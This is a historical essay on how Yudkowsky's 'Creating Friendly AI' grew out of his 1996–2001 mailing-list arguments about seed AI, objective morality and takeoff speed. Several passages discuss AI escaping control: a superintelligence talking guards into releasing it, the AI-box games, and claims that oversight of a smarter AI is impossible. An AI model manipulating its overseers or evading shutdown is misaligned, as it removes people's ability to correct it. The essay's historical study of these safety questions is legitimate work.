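# The origins of Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" in the early Singularity Institute

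## The race to the Singularity, 1996 to January 2000

*Creating Friendly AI* is a near-book-length design for a benevolent artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it in 2001 for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had co-founded the year before. "Friendly AI" was his term for AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. In 1996 Yudkowsky had held nearly the opposite view. He thought humanity should create a smarter-than-human mind as fast as possible, and he soon argued that choosing such a mind's values for it would be futile and dangerous.

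Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is self-taught and never attended college, as Scientific American's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* reports. In the 1990s he published on his own web pages and argued on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists. Transhumanists hope to use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, connects the Extropians' interest in genetic engineering, brain-computer links and nanotechnology with their political support for free speech, decentralized power and voluntary exchange.

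Yudkowsky took the idea that organized his work from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993), in the essay reproduced as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterward. In an earlier book, Vinge had called the event a "singularity", a point past which extrapolation from human history fails. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled reading that passage in a library copy and thinking first that Vinge was right, then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" more narrowly than Vinge, to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

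### "Staring into the Singularity"

On 18 November 1996, a few months after reading Vinge, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two new web pages to the list in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. "Staring into the Singularity" was meant to persuade readers that they could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves, and that discussing life after the Singularity was therefore futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

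Some of the 1996 text survives because Yudkowsky quoted it two weeks later in a list message, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). The quoted text includes his definition of smartness as what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. He then imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", a step up after which everything a mind could once comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect and everything it could once invent becomes simply obvious. A mind one such step above ours would take in all human knowledge at a glance, the way a person sees a picture. Yudkowsky considered a single step of this kind enough to count as a Singularity.

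The essay also calculates how quickly computers would improve if AIs did the research. Suppose human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. Then AIs with human ability take over, running on the computers they are improving. Each doubling still takes two years of work, but after each one the AIs do that work twice as fast.

| Doubling | Speed of the AI researchers during it | Calendar time needed | Total time elapsed |
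|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512× | about 34 hours | 3.996 years |

The intervals form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which sums to 4. After *n* doublings, 4(1 − ½ⁿ) years have passed and the machines are 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start. On paper, infinitely many doublings occur within four years. Human researchers working at a constant pace would have achieved two in that time.

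The two-year doubling time may not date from 1996. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the passage from a later revision, in which Yudkowsky used estimates for current computers and the human brain to get a date of 2021. An archived copy, Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, dates from May 2001. When he discussed the example on the list in September 1998, he gave a doubling time of eighteen months, which would reduce the total to three years.

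In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that he meant the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not a forecast. He wrote that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still considered the example pessimistic, because it left out quantum computing, nanotechnology (building objects and machines molecule by molecule) and any gain in intelligence as opposed to speed.

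This also assumes that thinking is the only part of research that takes time. If each round also needs a new chip factory, and the factory takes a year to build however fast its designers think, then every doubling takes at least a year and the series no longer has a finite sum. The economist Robin Hanson was unimpressed with Yudkowsky's case about timing and called it "suggestive prose". Yudkowsky replied in a second message that day, pointing Hanson to two longer documents, "Singularity Analysis" and "Coding a Transhuman AI".

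### "Coding a Transhuman AI"

Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, had announced the longer of the two on 7 September 1998, when it was about half finished and 210 kilobytes long. It is a design for what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than a human but can grow more intelligent by understanding and redesigning itself. Max More, a leading Extropian, had prompted it by doubting that human-level AI would quickly lead to AI far above human level. Yudkowsky started listing the properties of an AI that would settle the question, then realized the list needed its own page.

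The design divides the AI's abilities into "domdules", or domain modules. Each gives the AI a way to represent things in one domain, notice simple facts about them, understand how they serve a purpose, and invent new ones. The most important domdule handles computer code. Because humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive programs directly, including its own.

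*Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) used this design to describe how a seed AI might take off. It related three quantities: power (the available computing hardware), efficiency (how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware), and intelligence itself. A smarter AI can optimize its own code better, which raises its efficiency and makes it smarter again. Whether this continues depends on how many further units of intelligence, *r*, each added unit produces through self-improvement. If *r* stays at 0.5, one initial unit grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units and the process stalls, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains do not shrink, and he called the point where this begins the Transcend Point.

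He expected the main bottleneck to come before human level, when an AI can polish its routines but does not understand its own architecture well enough to design new abilities. After that, he predicted "a sharp snap upwards" that would rapidly pass the human level. He also offered a good argument for More's side, which was that humans all have roughly similar intelligence, and this might mean that minds in general get stuck at that level. He answered that human brains do not redesign their own wiring by thinking about it, so we can infer little from humans about a system that can.

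The analysis gives a condition for takeoff but no way to measure whether a real system would meet it, and Yudkowsky subtitled the page "A Series of Educated Guesses". He was less guarded on the list, where he thought that with hardware equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

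### Why safety seemed unnecessary

"Coding a Transhuman AI" has a section titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". The robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction obey built-in laws that forbid them to harm humans, and Yudkowsky thought programmers should put nothing of the kind into an AI. His reasons go back to *Re: Singularity-worship* in December 1996, where he defended the statement that "the Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" was Vinge's word for superhuman minds).

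Yudkowsky began by arguing that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, for example, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. These chains end in goals that evolution or upbringing installed and that have no further justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would therefore look for one that justified itself, which Yudkowsky identified with the meaning of life. He argued that this goal would hold for every mind, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would have to.

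By 1999 he had turned this into a design for an AI's goal system. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, wrote the central steps in near-code. The argument below combines those steps with the conclusion he drew from them elsewhere.

1. Start the AI with no goals at all.
2. Either at least one goal has real, nonzero value, with some unknown probability *p*, or every goal has a value of zero, with probability 1 − *p*.
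3. If every goal has a value of zero, then all actions are equally good, so this possibility cannot favor one action over another. The difference in expected value between actions *a* and *b* is *p* × [*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)] + (1 − *p*) × 0. Its sign is the same for any *p* above zero, and the AI can act as if real value exists.
4. The AI does not yet know which goal has value. It can adopt the interim goal of finding out, and greater intelligence is the best means to that.
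5. Once it is superintelligent, it discovers what has value and acts on it.

Humans can reason the same way, which makes building a superintelligence their interim goal. If real value exists, the superintelligence will find it and do what is right. If none exists, nothing is lost, because no outcome is worse than any other. Yudkowsky accepted this implication, writing in 1996 that if human lives had no objective meaning then, ethically speaking, he did not care whether humans were ground up for spare atoms. In *Singularity Analysis* he supposed that a superintelligence that became certain all goals were worthless would go quiet.

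The arithmetic in step 3 is fine, but step 5 assumes without justification that a mind that discovers what is right will be moved to do it. Years later, in the essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky described the flaw as equating "universally compelling argument" with "right" without justification. The two are different because an argument that moved every possible mind might recommend something terrible, and a mind could fully understand that an act is wrong and have no motive to refrain from it.

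His messages from the time support the later diagnosis. Yudkowsky's *Re: Socialism, Intelligence, and Posthumanity* (January 1999) defines "objective morality" as some unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "which motivates superintelligences". This definition makes superintelligences moral automatically, but leaves open whether any such object exists. When the Extropian Hal Finney asked whether objective morality really existed, Yudkowsky had replied on 4 December 1998 that the only honest answer was "I don't know".

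He had also stopped believing that an ethical superintelligence would be safe for humans. In 1996 he inferred that the Powers "won't knock us off". By September 1998, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure that they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. *Singularity Analysis* says that if superintelligences need atoms and do not consider humans valuable, "we're dead". So from 1998 his case for speed did not depend on humans surviving, because he held that building the superintelligence was right even if it killed everyone.

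### Bostrom's objection

Nick Bostrom, then at the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, disputed this on the Extropians list between 4 and 8 December 1998. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, first attacked the premise that nobody knows what objective morality requires. Everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun, he wrote, and they could easily agree on many such truths. But if people already have some moral knowledge, he argued, it is unclear whether they should bring about a Singularity no matter what. He was fairly sure that if a one-year delay would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it, the right thing to do would be to wait.

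Yudkowsky (1998), replying under the same subject line that day, would not say he knew torture was wrong, only that it was "not right" with at least 90 percent probability. He argued that if saving the people now alive really was the moral thing to do, superintelligences would see this too, and humans could leave the obligation to them. He conceded that if superintelligences were not bound by morality "we have a REAL problem", and he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it", an experiment that humanity might not survive.

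Yudkowsky accepted the risk because he thought waiting was worse. On 2 December, he had written that as technology advances, destroying the world takes fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology could do it (Yudkowsky 1998). He thought an agreement to go slowly would fail because somebody would have a strong motive to cheat. Bostrom granted that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb, but thought the right amount of caution depended on circumstances, such as the state of nanotechnology at the time.

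Bostrom's main objection was that intelligence does not imply morality. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. A superintelligence should be able to recognize good and bad, but whether it acts accordingly depends on what motivates it. He concluded that its builders should give it strong moral drives and tie them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and said that under an overly rigid definition the AI might keep people alive and screaming for billions of years, forbidding them to change themselves or even relieve their boredom. He argued that any mistake in the initial values would either cancel out as the AI improved itself or grow without limit. He gave imposed values about a 1 percent chance of leading to something like paradise. He also thought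 it immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans, since kindness to humans might not be what morality requires.

Bostrom (1998) answered the next day. He admitted that a mistake might be fatal but thought that careful design could reduce the danger, for instance with a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. Even if favoring human survival were slightly immoral, he would still do it, "simply because we want to survive". He added that the universe has enough resources to be generous and that human life might turn out to have great moral value. On 8 December, in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality* (1998), he explained that he had in mind choosing the AI's values so that it would not want to hurt anyone, rather than coercion.

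Yudkowsky had found a real difficulty in Bostrom's proposal. A value that sounds harmless in English can have horrible consequences when a powerful system applies it literally, and a vote on the AI's laws presupposes an AI that already cares about votes. This is a reason to choose an AI's values carefully, but it does not show that an AI would do better if nobody chose them. That conclusion depended on self-improving minds converging on moral truth, and Yudkowsky wrote in the same message that he could only "hope and pray" that they would.

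The two came a little closer in February 1999. Bostrom pointed out that if an objective morality exists, a superintelligence that starts with respect for human rights will discover it anyway and revise its values, so the starting values can do no harm. In *Re: FAQ Additions*, Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that outcome, though he would have preferred to give the AI knowledge from which it could derive such goals itself. He worried that goals imposed at startup would conflict with the ones the AI worked out later and drive it insane. Four days later, in *Re: Posthuman mind control* (1999), he wrote that he did not intend to let "selfish, badly programmed" AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity, which might have intrinsic moral value. He thus accepted that bad programming could be dangerous in the early stages, but he still expected an AI to outgrow whatever its programmers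 had put in.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a complex self-modifying system, but drew a different conclusion. On 7 December 1998 he asked why anyone should build a seed AI at all (Brown 1998). He proposed removing the dangerous parts from the design in "Coding a Transhuman AI". The program would have one goal at a time and stop running when it reached that goal. It would have no module for thinking about its own thought, and though it could write and modify other programs, it could not recode itself while running. Brown expected such a tool to improve more slowly than a seed AI but to be ready much sooner, perhaps soon enough for people to enhance their own intelligence before any AI could take over. The proposal's main weakness is that he listed writing better AIs among the tool's uses, so its owners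 could ask it for the seed AI he wanted to avoid.

### "The Plan to Singularity"

Yudkowsky went ahead with the seed AI. By his own account, he saw a complete path to it before dawn on 28 April 1999. He published the result as *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January 2000. The surviving text is version 1.0.10, last modified in April 2001, with notes marking much of it as obsolete.

The plan was a race between AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky considered AI the best candidate for bringing about the Singularity and nanotechnology the most likely cause of human extinction, so a seed AI had to be running before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnological weapons. He set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. He stressed that these dates were deadlines rather than predictions, since progress might be slower in both fields but nobody could count on having until 2020.

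Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build, so he planned to spread the work. Volunteers would develop the core architecture, "Aicore", as open-source software, as they had developed the Linux operating system. The AI industry that grew on top of it would sell a modest product, AI that helped programmers write and debug ordinary business software. Companies would pay for it because software was so expensive, and their money would fund improvements in understanding code, the skill a seed AI needs. The technical timeline starts with Flare, a new programming language, and a simple first AI named Chrystalyn. It continues through a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that can optimize itself, and ends with the seed AI.

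Under the plan, a nonprofit called the "Singularity Institute" would pay for the prototype and the final seed AI project. Yudkowsky imagined one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen staff later, with most of the money coming from Silicon Valley millionaires. The plan also covers opposition from the public and governments. Yudkowsky recommended keeping backups in several countries and being ready to move the project to Australia or China, or even underground, if regulation threatened it. The Institute that he and others founded that July soon gave up the plan's open-source approach.

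He wrote much less about what values the AI should have. The opening chapter has sections on open source, the AI industry, publicity, the nonprofit, opponents and the health of the computer business, but none on the AI's values. It defines success as the existence of at least one transhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe and take the next step into the future. According to the plan's statement of purpose, the seed AI will improve itself until "it can decide what to do next".

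## The Singularity Institute and the turn to safety, 2000 to early 2001

Five weeks after publishing the plan, Yudkowsky started a new mailing list, SL4. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how radical a future a person could discuss calmly. He explained that October that a person's level was supposed to depend on what no longer shocked them, not on how much they knew. Someone at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at around minus three because pyramids could still impress them. By then almost everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated people, and he thought he should probably revise his definition to match.

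He had started an earlier list in 1999 for Singularitarians, people who work to bring the Singularity about rather than merely expect it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, admired the "concentrated future shock" of the Extropians at their best, but noted a repeated complaint that they spent too little time on what to do now. SL4 was also stricter than the Extropians list. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. It was moderated, and members were supposed to discuss advanced topics without going over the basics again.

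The early messages on SL4 varied in seriousness. On 12 March 2000 a member called Patrick posted a Washington Post article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies could cause something like human extinction within two generations. Three weeks later Greg A, the chief executive of a company called Fact Technologies, replied with a proposal to extend humanity's control of the universe using technology of the kind his company was developing. He recommended a voicemail service as a working example of "social automation". SL4 also attracted people who were building AI, such as Ben Goertzel, the developer of a system called Webmind.

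### "Coding a Transhuman AI 2"

Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" (CaTAI) on 18 May 2000, writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He had rushed it out for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization in Palo Alto, and planned to bring a copy if he could print all 180 kilobytes. He told Foresight's readers in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* that he expected to extend the paper considerably but that the published sections were complete.

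The paper divided intelligence into parts with different jobs. Yudkowsky used this division to answer the objection that an AI trying to increase its own intelligence would have a circular goal. He pointed out that the human brain has more than a hundred anatomically distinct areas, each with a narrower task, which together produce intelligence. An AI with a similar structure could work on one part at a time, such as by speeding up its memory, without having to know what intelligence is in general. Yudkowsky argued that such improvements would eventually add up to a more intelligent whole.

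The codic cortex had a smaller role than in 1998, when the module for code was also supposed to invent programs. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote in *What is a codic cortex?* that it "doesn't write code. It sees code." A human can work out what a tic-tac-toe program is for by reading it line by line, but in a long program loses track of how the lines relate to the purpose. The AI would perceive all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. It could do this by running each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of what the line does. A missing safety check would then stand out as an edge does to the eye. The AI would need this perception to form the concept "tic-tac-toe", and would need the concept to imagine new code to fit it.

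He contrasted this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined individual positions in an enormous search, but as far as Yudkowsky understood its design, it would not detect a pattern that recurred across them. Kasparov had no special brain area for chess, but he could form concepts about what he saw on the board.

Hal Finney, who had questioned Yudkowsky about objective morality in 1998, doubted that a codic cortex could do more than existing tools. Compilers could already parse and improve small stretches of code. He argued that going further required a deep understanding of what the code was for, which an unintelligent fragment of a brain would not have. Dan Fabulich, another list member, answered on 20 May that a fragment could do part of the work if the rest of the mind gave it something to do. The AI would have a detailed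 idea of what it was trying to improve, much of it put in by hand.

Fabulich, in his answer, and Yudkowsky, in his explanation four days later, both conceded a good deal to Finney. The understanding Finney asked for has to come from the layers that form concepts and pursue goals, which nobody had built. Fabulich sometimes wondered whether Yudkowsky was only saying that transhuman AI would be easy once someone had coded an AI by hand. The argument about separate parts has a similar gap, because an AI can improve a part only if it knows what the part should do well, and better parts do not guarantee a better mind. Yudkowsky kept working on the missing layers, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) arranged the whole system into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

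CaTAI 2 also led Yudkowsky to drop the open-source volunteers and AI industry from the January plan. In June he said the point of CaTAI was to break intelligence down so that programmers would "know what we're doing" as they wrote each line. With that understanding, the project might need far fewer people. On 1 September he marked large parts of the January plan obsolete. He explained in a note that a private team would now design the seed AI in three stages, with the old strategy as a fallback if the problem proved harder than he expected.

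He gave the list another reason on 23 September. Samantha Atkins, a list member (not the Institute's co-founder Sabine Atkins), had asked what right he had to keep useful technology private, and why he thought his group did not need other people to check its work. Yudkowsky replied that he had first turned away from open source because half-finished seed AIs could disrupt the economy. He thought humanity would adjust if it had to live with the disruption for fifty years, but that it could avoid the disruption altogether. By then he also doubted that an AI industry would help much, and he regretted that he had seen no one extend the ideas in CaTAI to areas it did not cover. This last remark rather supports Atkins's objection, since few people could have told him whether the theory was wrong if so few understood it well enough to extend it.

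### The founding

Yudkowsky was already thinking about an organization in 1999, when he asked the Extropians how their own institute and Foresight had found their first members and money, and warned them not to take the question as a promise (*History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky, 1999). On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Wikipedia's article on the Institute, reproduced on a web page titled *Yudkowsky* (2005), gives the date as 22 July and the place as Atlanta. According to the article, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropians list.

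Brian Atkins provided the startup money and served as director, and Yudkowsky was research fellow. The Institute did not begin accepting tax-deductible donations until the following April, when Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it had become a public charity.

On 3 September 2000 a list member, Natasha Vita-More, asked whether the Institute meant to research the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that he and his colleagues had compared the alternatives and knew this one to be significantly more promising, and that time was valuable.

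### Whether a superintelligence can be caged

Members of the Extropians list congratulated the founders, and the thread soon turned into an argument about why an AI would want to be friendly. Michael Lorrey expected the first superintelligence to resemble a human mind, since programmers prefer to reuse what works. He thought it would learn market principles and help people in exchange for computing power and autonomy. He also thought proper oversight would quickly put down any superintelligence that turned out to be a psychopath.

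Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that Lorrey had assumed the AI would want independence without explaining how that wish would get into it. Humans have such wishes because they evolved, he argued, and a designed mind need not share them. He also thought oversight was impossible unless the overseer was more intelligent than the AI. People had to make their decisions before the seed AI became superintelligent, he wrote, because afterward they could not put it down "like some kind of wounded pet".

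Lorrey then suggested denying the AI any physical capabilities. Yudkowsky argued later that day that a superintelligence would have physical capabilities as long as it could communicate at all, even through one line of text on a monitor in a guarded laboratory, because it could manipulate the guards like anything else in its environment. This is a good reason not to rely on physical restrictions, but he assumed that enough intelligence would find words that worked on any guard. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky played an AI against two human gatekeepers, in March and July 2002, and both released it. If a human can do this, a superintelligence probably can too, though two volunteers are weak evidence about a laboratory with several guards and strict rules.

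Yudkowsky did not believe in confining an AI, so he wanted one that would not need to be confined. He objected to the word "control" because it suggests a slavemaster and a slave who already has conflicting desires, whereas an AI's builders decide what it will want. Bostrom had made nearly the same distinction in December 1998, and Yudkowsky was now working on something close to the proposal he himself had rejected then.

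Yudkowsky wrote that one does not do "research" in this area: "One gets it right the first time." He allowed for mistakes by the programmers, but they had to build an AI that wanted to correct them. An AI that was intelligent enough would not make mistakes of its own when it changed itself, and one that was not should be able to recognize this and help the programmers add safeguards.

A member posting as Zero Powers called this "a very thin line of 'what-ifs'". Yudkowsky answered that the AI would accept help if trusting its programmers really was correct. The programmers therefore had to be honest with it and sincerely want it to understand, which he considered an engineering requirement. He did not expect the AI to return their kindness. The scheme still requires a young AI to want the right thing before it can understand why it is right. Yudkowsky admitted he was being unclear and said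 he had no time to explain the difficult parts, which concerned meaning and interpretation.

By January 2001 Yudkowsky was making the point more briefly. When someone on the list wrote that any useful AI would be uncontrollable, he replied that "uncontrollable" and "friendly" were independent properties, since nobody could control Gandhi or Martin Luther King and both were altruistic. He presented the comparison only as a clarification of terms, and it does not explain how to build a machine with both properties.

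### Slow growth or a very fast rise

Eugene Leitl, another Extropian, doubted that anyone could program a superintelligence by hand. He thought the only route to robust AI in sight was to copy biology, either by reproducing the brain's development in a machine or by breeding programs. On 24 September, after Yudkowsky complained that nobody was bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals, Leitl told him to stop posting and produce specifications, source code and a "killer demo". But Leitl also worried about what would happen if AI development succeeded, and a week later he favored giving it up temporarily, a position he said he would not have dreamed of holding before. He asked Yudkowsky and Atkins to reconsider whether they would end up with what they were trying to build, especially if they used evolutionary methods.

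Atkins answered that the Institute had no plans to use such methods and that other people would build AI anyway. As evidence he forwarded a message that Goertzel had posted to SL4 on 1 October. Goertzel had no "big" concerns about an AI turning evil for reasons of its own, and worried more about evil humans using it. He argued that AI systems on the internet would grow up without predators or prey, survive by being useful to people, and have no inborn urge for aggression.

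Goertzel included an excerpt from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, about a society of many Webminds. A programmer could make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness increase when it senses that others are happy. He thought a compassionate community would work better than a selfish one, but a single selfish Webmind could exploit everyone else in it, and others would see it succeed and copy it. He did not think any central authority could police the internet, so compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even if this left them somewhat worse off. But they would first have to recognize selfishness, and selfish Webminds would learn to disguise it. Goertzel concluded that AI society would have some of the nastiness of human society, though he doubted that it would come to war, because Webminds could change themselves much faster than humans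 can.

Refusing to deal with selfish minds works only as long as they need something from the others. Goertzel thought that in a decade or so Webminds might be able to rewrite their own code. If one of them made itself far more intelligent than the rest this way, it would have no reason to care about being shunned. Yudkowsky wanted to prepare for this case. On 24 October he described Goertzel as expecting a transhuman AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

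The second argument is stronger because it does not require agreement on the odds. A design that stays safe during a very fast rise should usually stay safe during a slow one. A design that depends on gradual correction by people or other AIs could fail completely if there is no time for it. But designing for a fast rise takes extra time, which mattered to Yudkowsky because he believed he was racing nanotechnology. It is also hard to do without experience of slower systems, and Leitl had asked him to provide that.

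In the same message Yudkowsky dismissed Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who had attended his talk on Friendly AI at a recent Foresight gathering. Minsky had warned that an AI asked to prove the Goldbach conjecture, a famous open problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to stop people from interfering. Yudkowsky considered this an elementary case of a subgoal overriding the supergoal it is supposed to serve, and wrote that he had "written him off unless something new pops up". His diagnosis is right if the AI works on the conjecture in order to benefit people, since killing them would defeat the purpose. But if proving the conjecture is itself the supergoal, killing people serves it, as Minsky warned.

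### When and why Yudkowsky turned

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, his 2008 recollection, Yudkowsky traces his turn to safety to a thought he had in 2000. He still believed he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right, in which case nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over who built it. Then it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Those people would have a reason to support a rival project that respected this wish, and the resulting conflict could hinder the work even if life did have meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would probably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins honesty about what the money was for.

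So Yudkowsky began to design a backup morality, for use only if superintelligences turned out not to derive their goals from pure logic. He remembers it as a small fix to a theory he otherwise thought perfect. But he had to work out for the first time how to give an AI a morality, and he credits that work, more than his reason for starting it, with changing his mind.

The timing of the messages from 2000 fits this account fairly well. On 5 September, less than six weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky was already treating friendliness as something programmers had to get right. That day Finney argued that an AI could no more choose its own goals than a person could prove their own axioms, because choosing requires goals to choose by. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?", although in 1999 he had proposed starting an AI with no goals at all. Readers of his web pages still attributed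 his earlier view to him. The same day, a member posting as xgl understood him to mean that a superintelligence would act only on what was objectively right.

On 23 September Yudkowsky corrected his old view, writing that greater intelligence brought a greater ability to see what is moral but not a greater tendency to act on it. He dated the mistake to "the early days", around 1996. That date is too early, since his definition of objective morality still assumed such a tendency in January 1999.

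Yudkowsky made the clearest statement on 6 November, when he told the list that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as "the default assumption". He wrote that he had since gotten over this and could now describe friendliness strictly in terms of cause and effect. If the thought about Atkins came after the founding, the main change took a few months at most. But the essay does not give a month for that thought, so the change may have started earlier.

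His motive is harder to confirm. Neither the September message nor the November one mentions Atkins or a backup morality. His concern about conflict over who builds the AI is better supported. In June 2002 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the main question behind *Creating Friendly AI* was how to "make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are". He said the programmers were standing in for humanity, and that if their personal morals shaped the AI, they would be stealing the Singularity from everyone else. This is close to the worry he described in 2008, but he wrote it nearly two years after the turn to safety.

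In the essay, Yudkowsky also presents as his own discovery an idea close to one Bostrom had put to him in 1998, that people want to survive whether or not morality requires it. He does not mention Bostrom. He may have forgotten the exchange, or the argument may have begun to matter to him only once someone he knew was paying for the work.

The Institute's stated purpose, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", does not establish what the founders intended in July 2000. Timelines dates this wording from 2000. If the founders wrote it that July, Yudkowsky had turned to safety before the Institute existed, contrary to the account given here. But the quotation comes from a Form 990, a tax return that American charities file after the end of the year it covers, so the wording may date from 2001 or later.

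The organization, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, gives a different purpose on its website, where it describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". That goal matches what Yudkowsky told Vita-More on 3 September 2000, but two days later he was insisting on getting friendliness right the first time. People often repeat MIRI's description as if speed had been the only aim.

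Yudkowsky still wanted to build AI quickly after he took up safety. On 29 September he rejected any attempt to coerce other AI researchers and said he could only write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be the first to build one. In February 2001 he accepted that the dangers Joy described were more or less real but called Joy's remedies "unworkable". Joy wanted relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing a dangerous technology. When the Singularity Institute became a charity that April, its announcement, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed Friendly AI among its subjects of study and gave its long-term purpose as building the first transhuman AI.

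In September 2000 Yudkowsky put CaTAI aside for a while to write what he called a small subpaper on Friendly AI. It took longer than he expected. When he released it for comment on 18 April 2001, it was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of the rest of CaTAI (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*).

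## "Creating Friendly AI" and the Guidelines, April to June 2001

On 18 April, Yudkowsky released version 0.9 of "Creating Friendly AI" as an "open commentary" draft, with the official launch planned for mid-June. In *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, he invited the Foresight Institute's readers to discuss the draft at that weekend's gathering and wrote that it brought the subject from pure speculation into "technical speculation".

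According to the version history in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the text grew from 187 kilobytes on 16 January to 437 on 21 March. Yudkowsky then added about 300 kilobytes in under three weeks. In April the work was still part of "Coding a Transhuman AI" and was titled "Friendly AI". He made it a separate document on 18 May, and by 12 June it had reached 909 kilobytes. The late additions included more on how goals depend on their consequences and on what a young AI should do if it suddenly starts improving very fast. He recorded a few "minor suggested bugfixes" in April but credited no reader with a change to the design.

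The mailing lists contributed more to the document before the draft than after it. Yudkowsky compiled its FAQ from questions he had heard on the lists over the years, and in his release message he asked people to check the FAQ before commenting. One question was whether all morality is relative. He answered that if 95 percent of people agree that an AI wiping out humanity would be bad, the programmers have at least one definite target. Another question was "Who are you to decide what 'Friendliness' is?" He replied, "Absolutely nobody!" and wrote that once the AI had grown up, its programmers' morality should count no more than anyone else's.

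### Safeguards that do not depend on weakness

Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Such a solution might work at first, but an AI that kept improving would eventually outgrow the limit or discover the truth. He compared the problem to building a bridge, where a cautious engineer assumes traffic will be much heavier than expected.

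| Assumption that makes the task easier | Assumption Yudkowsky designed for |
|---|---|
| The AI takes months or years to surpass humans | It takes weeks or hours |
| It needs human help to improve | It redesigns itself without help |
| It must cooperate with people to survive | It has its own nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| Someone can switch off the first version | The first version to surpass humans must contain no irreparable error |
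| The programmers fully understand the problem | They make fundamental philosophical mistakes |

Yudkowsky allowed safeguards that the AI could accept. The programmers could even install a hidden shutdown mechanism, as long as the AI, if it later found the mechanism, would agree that its earlier self had needed one.

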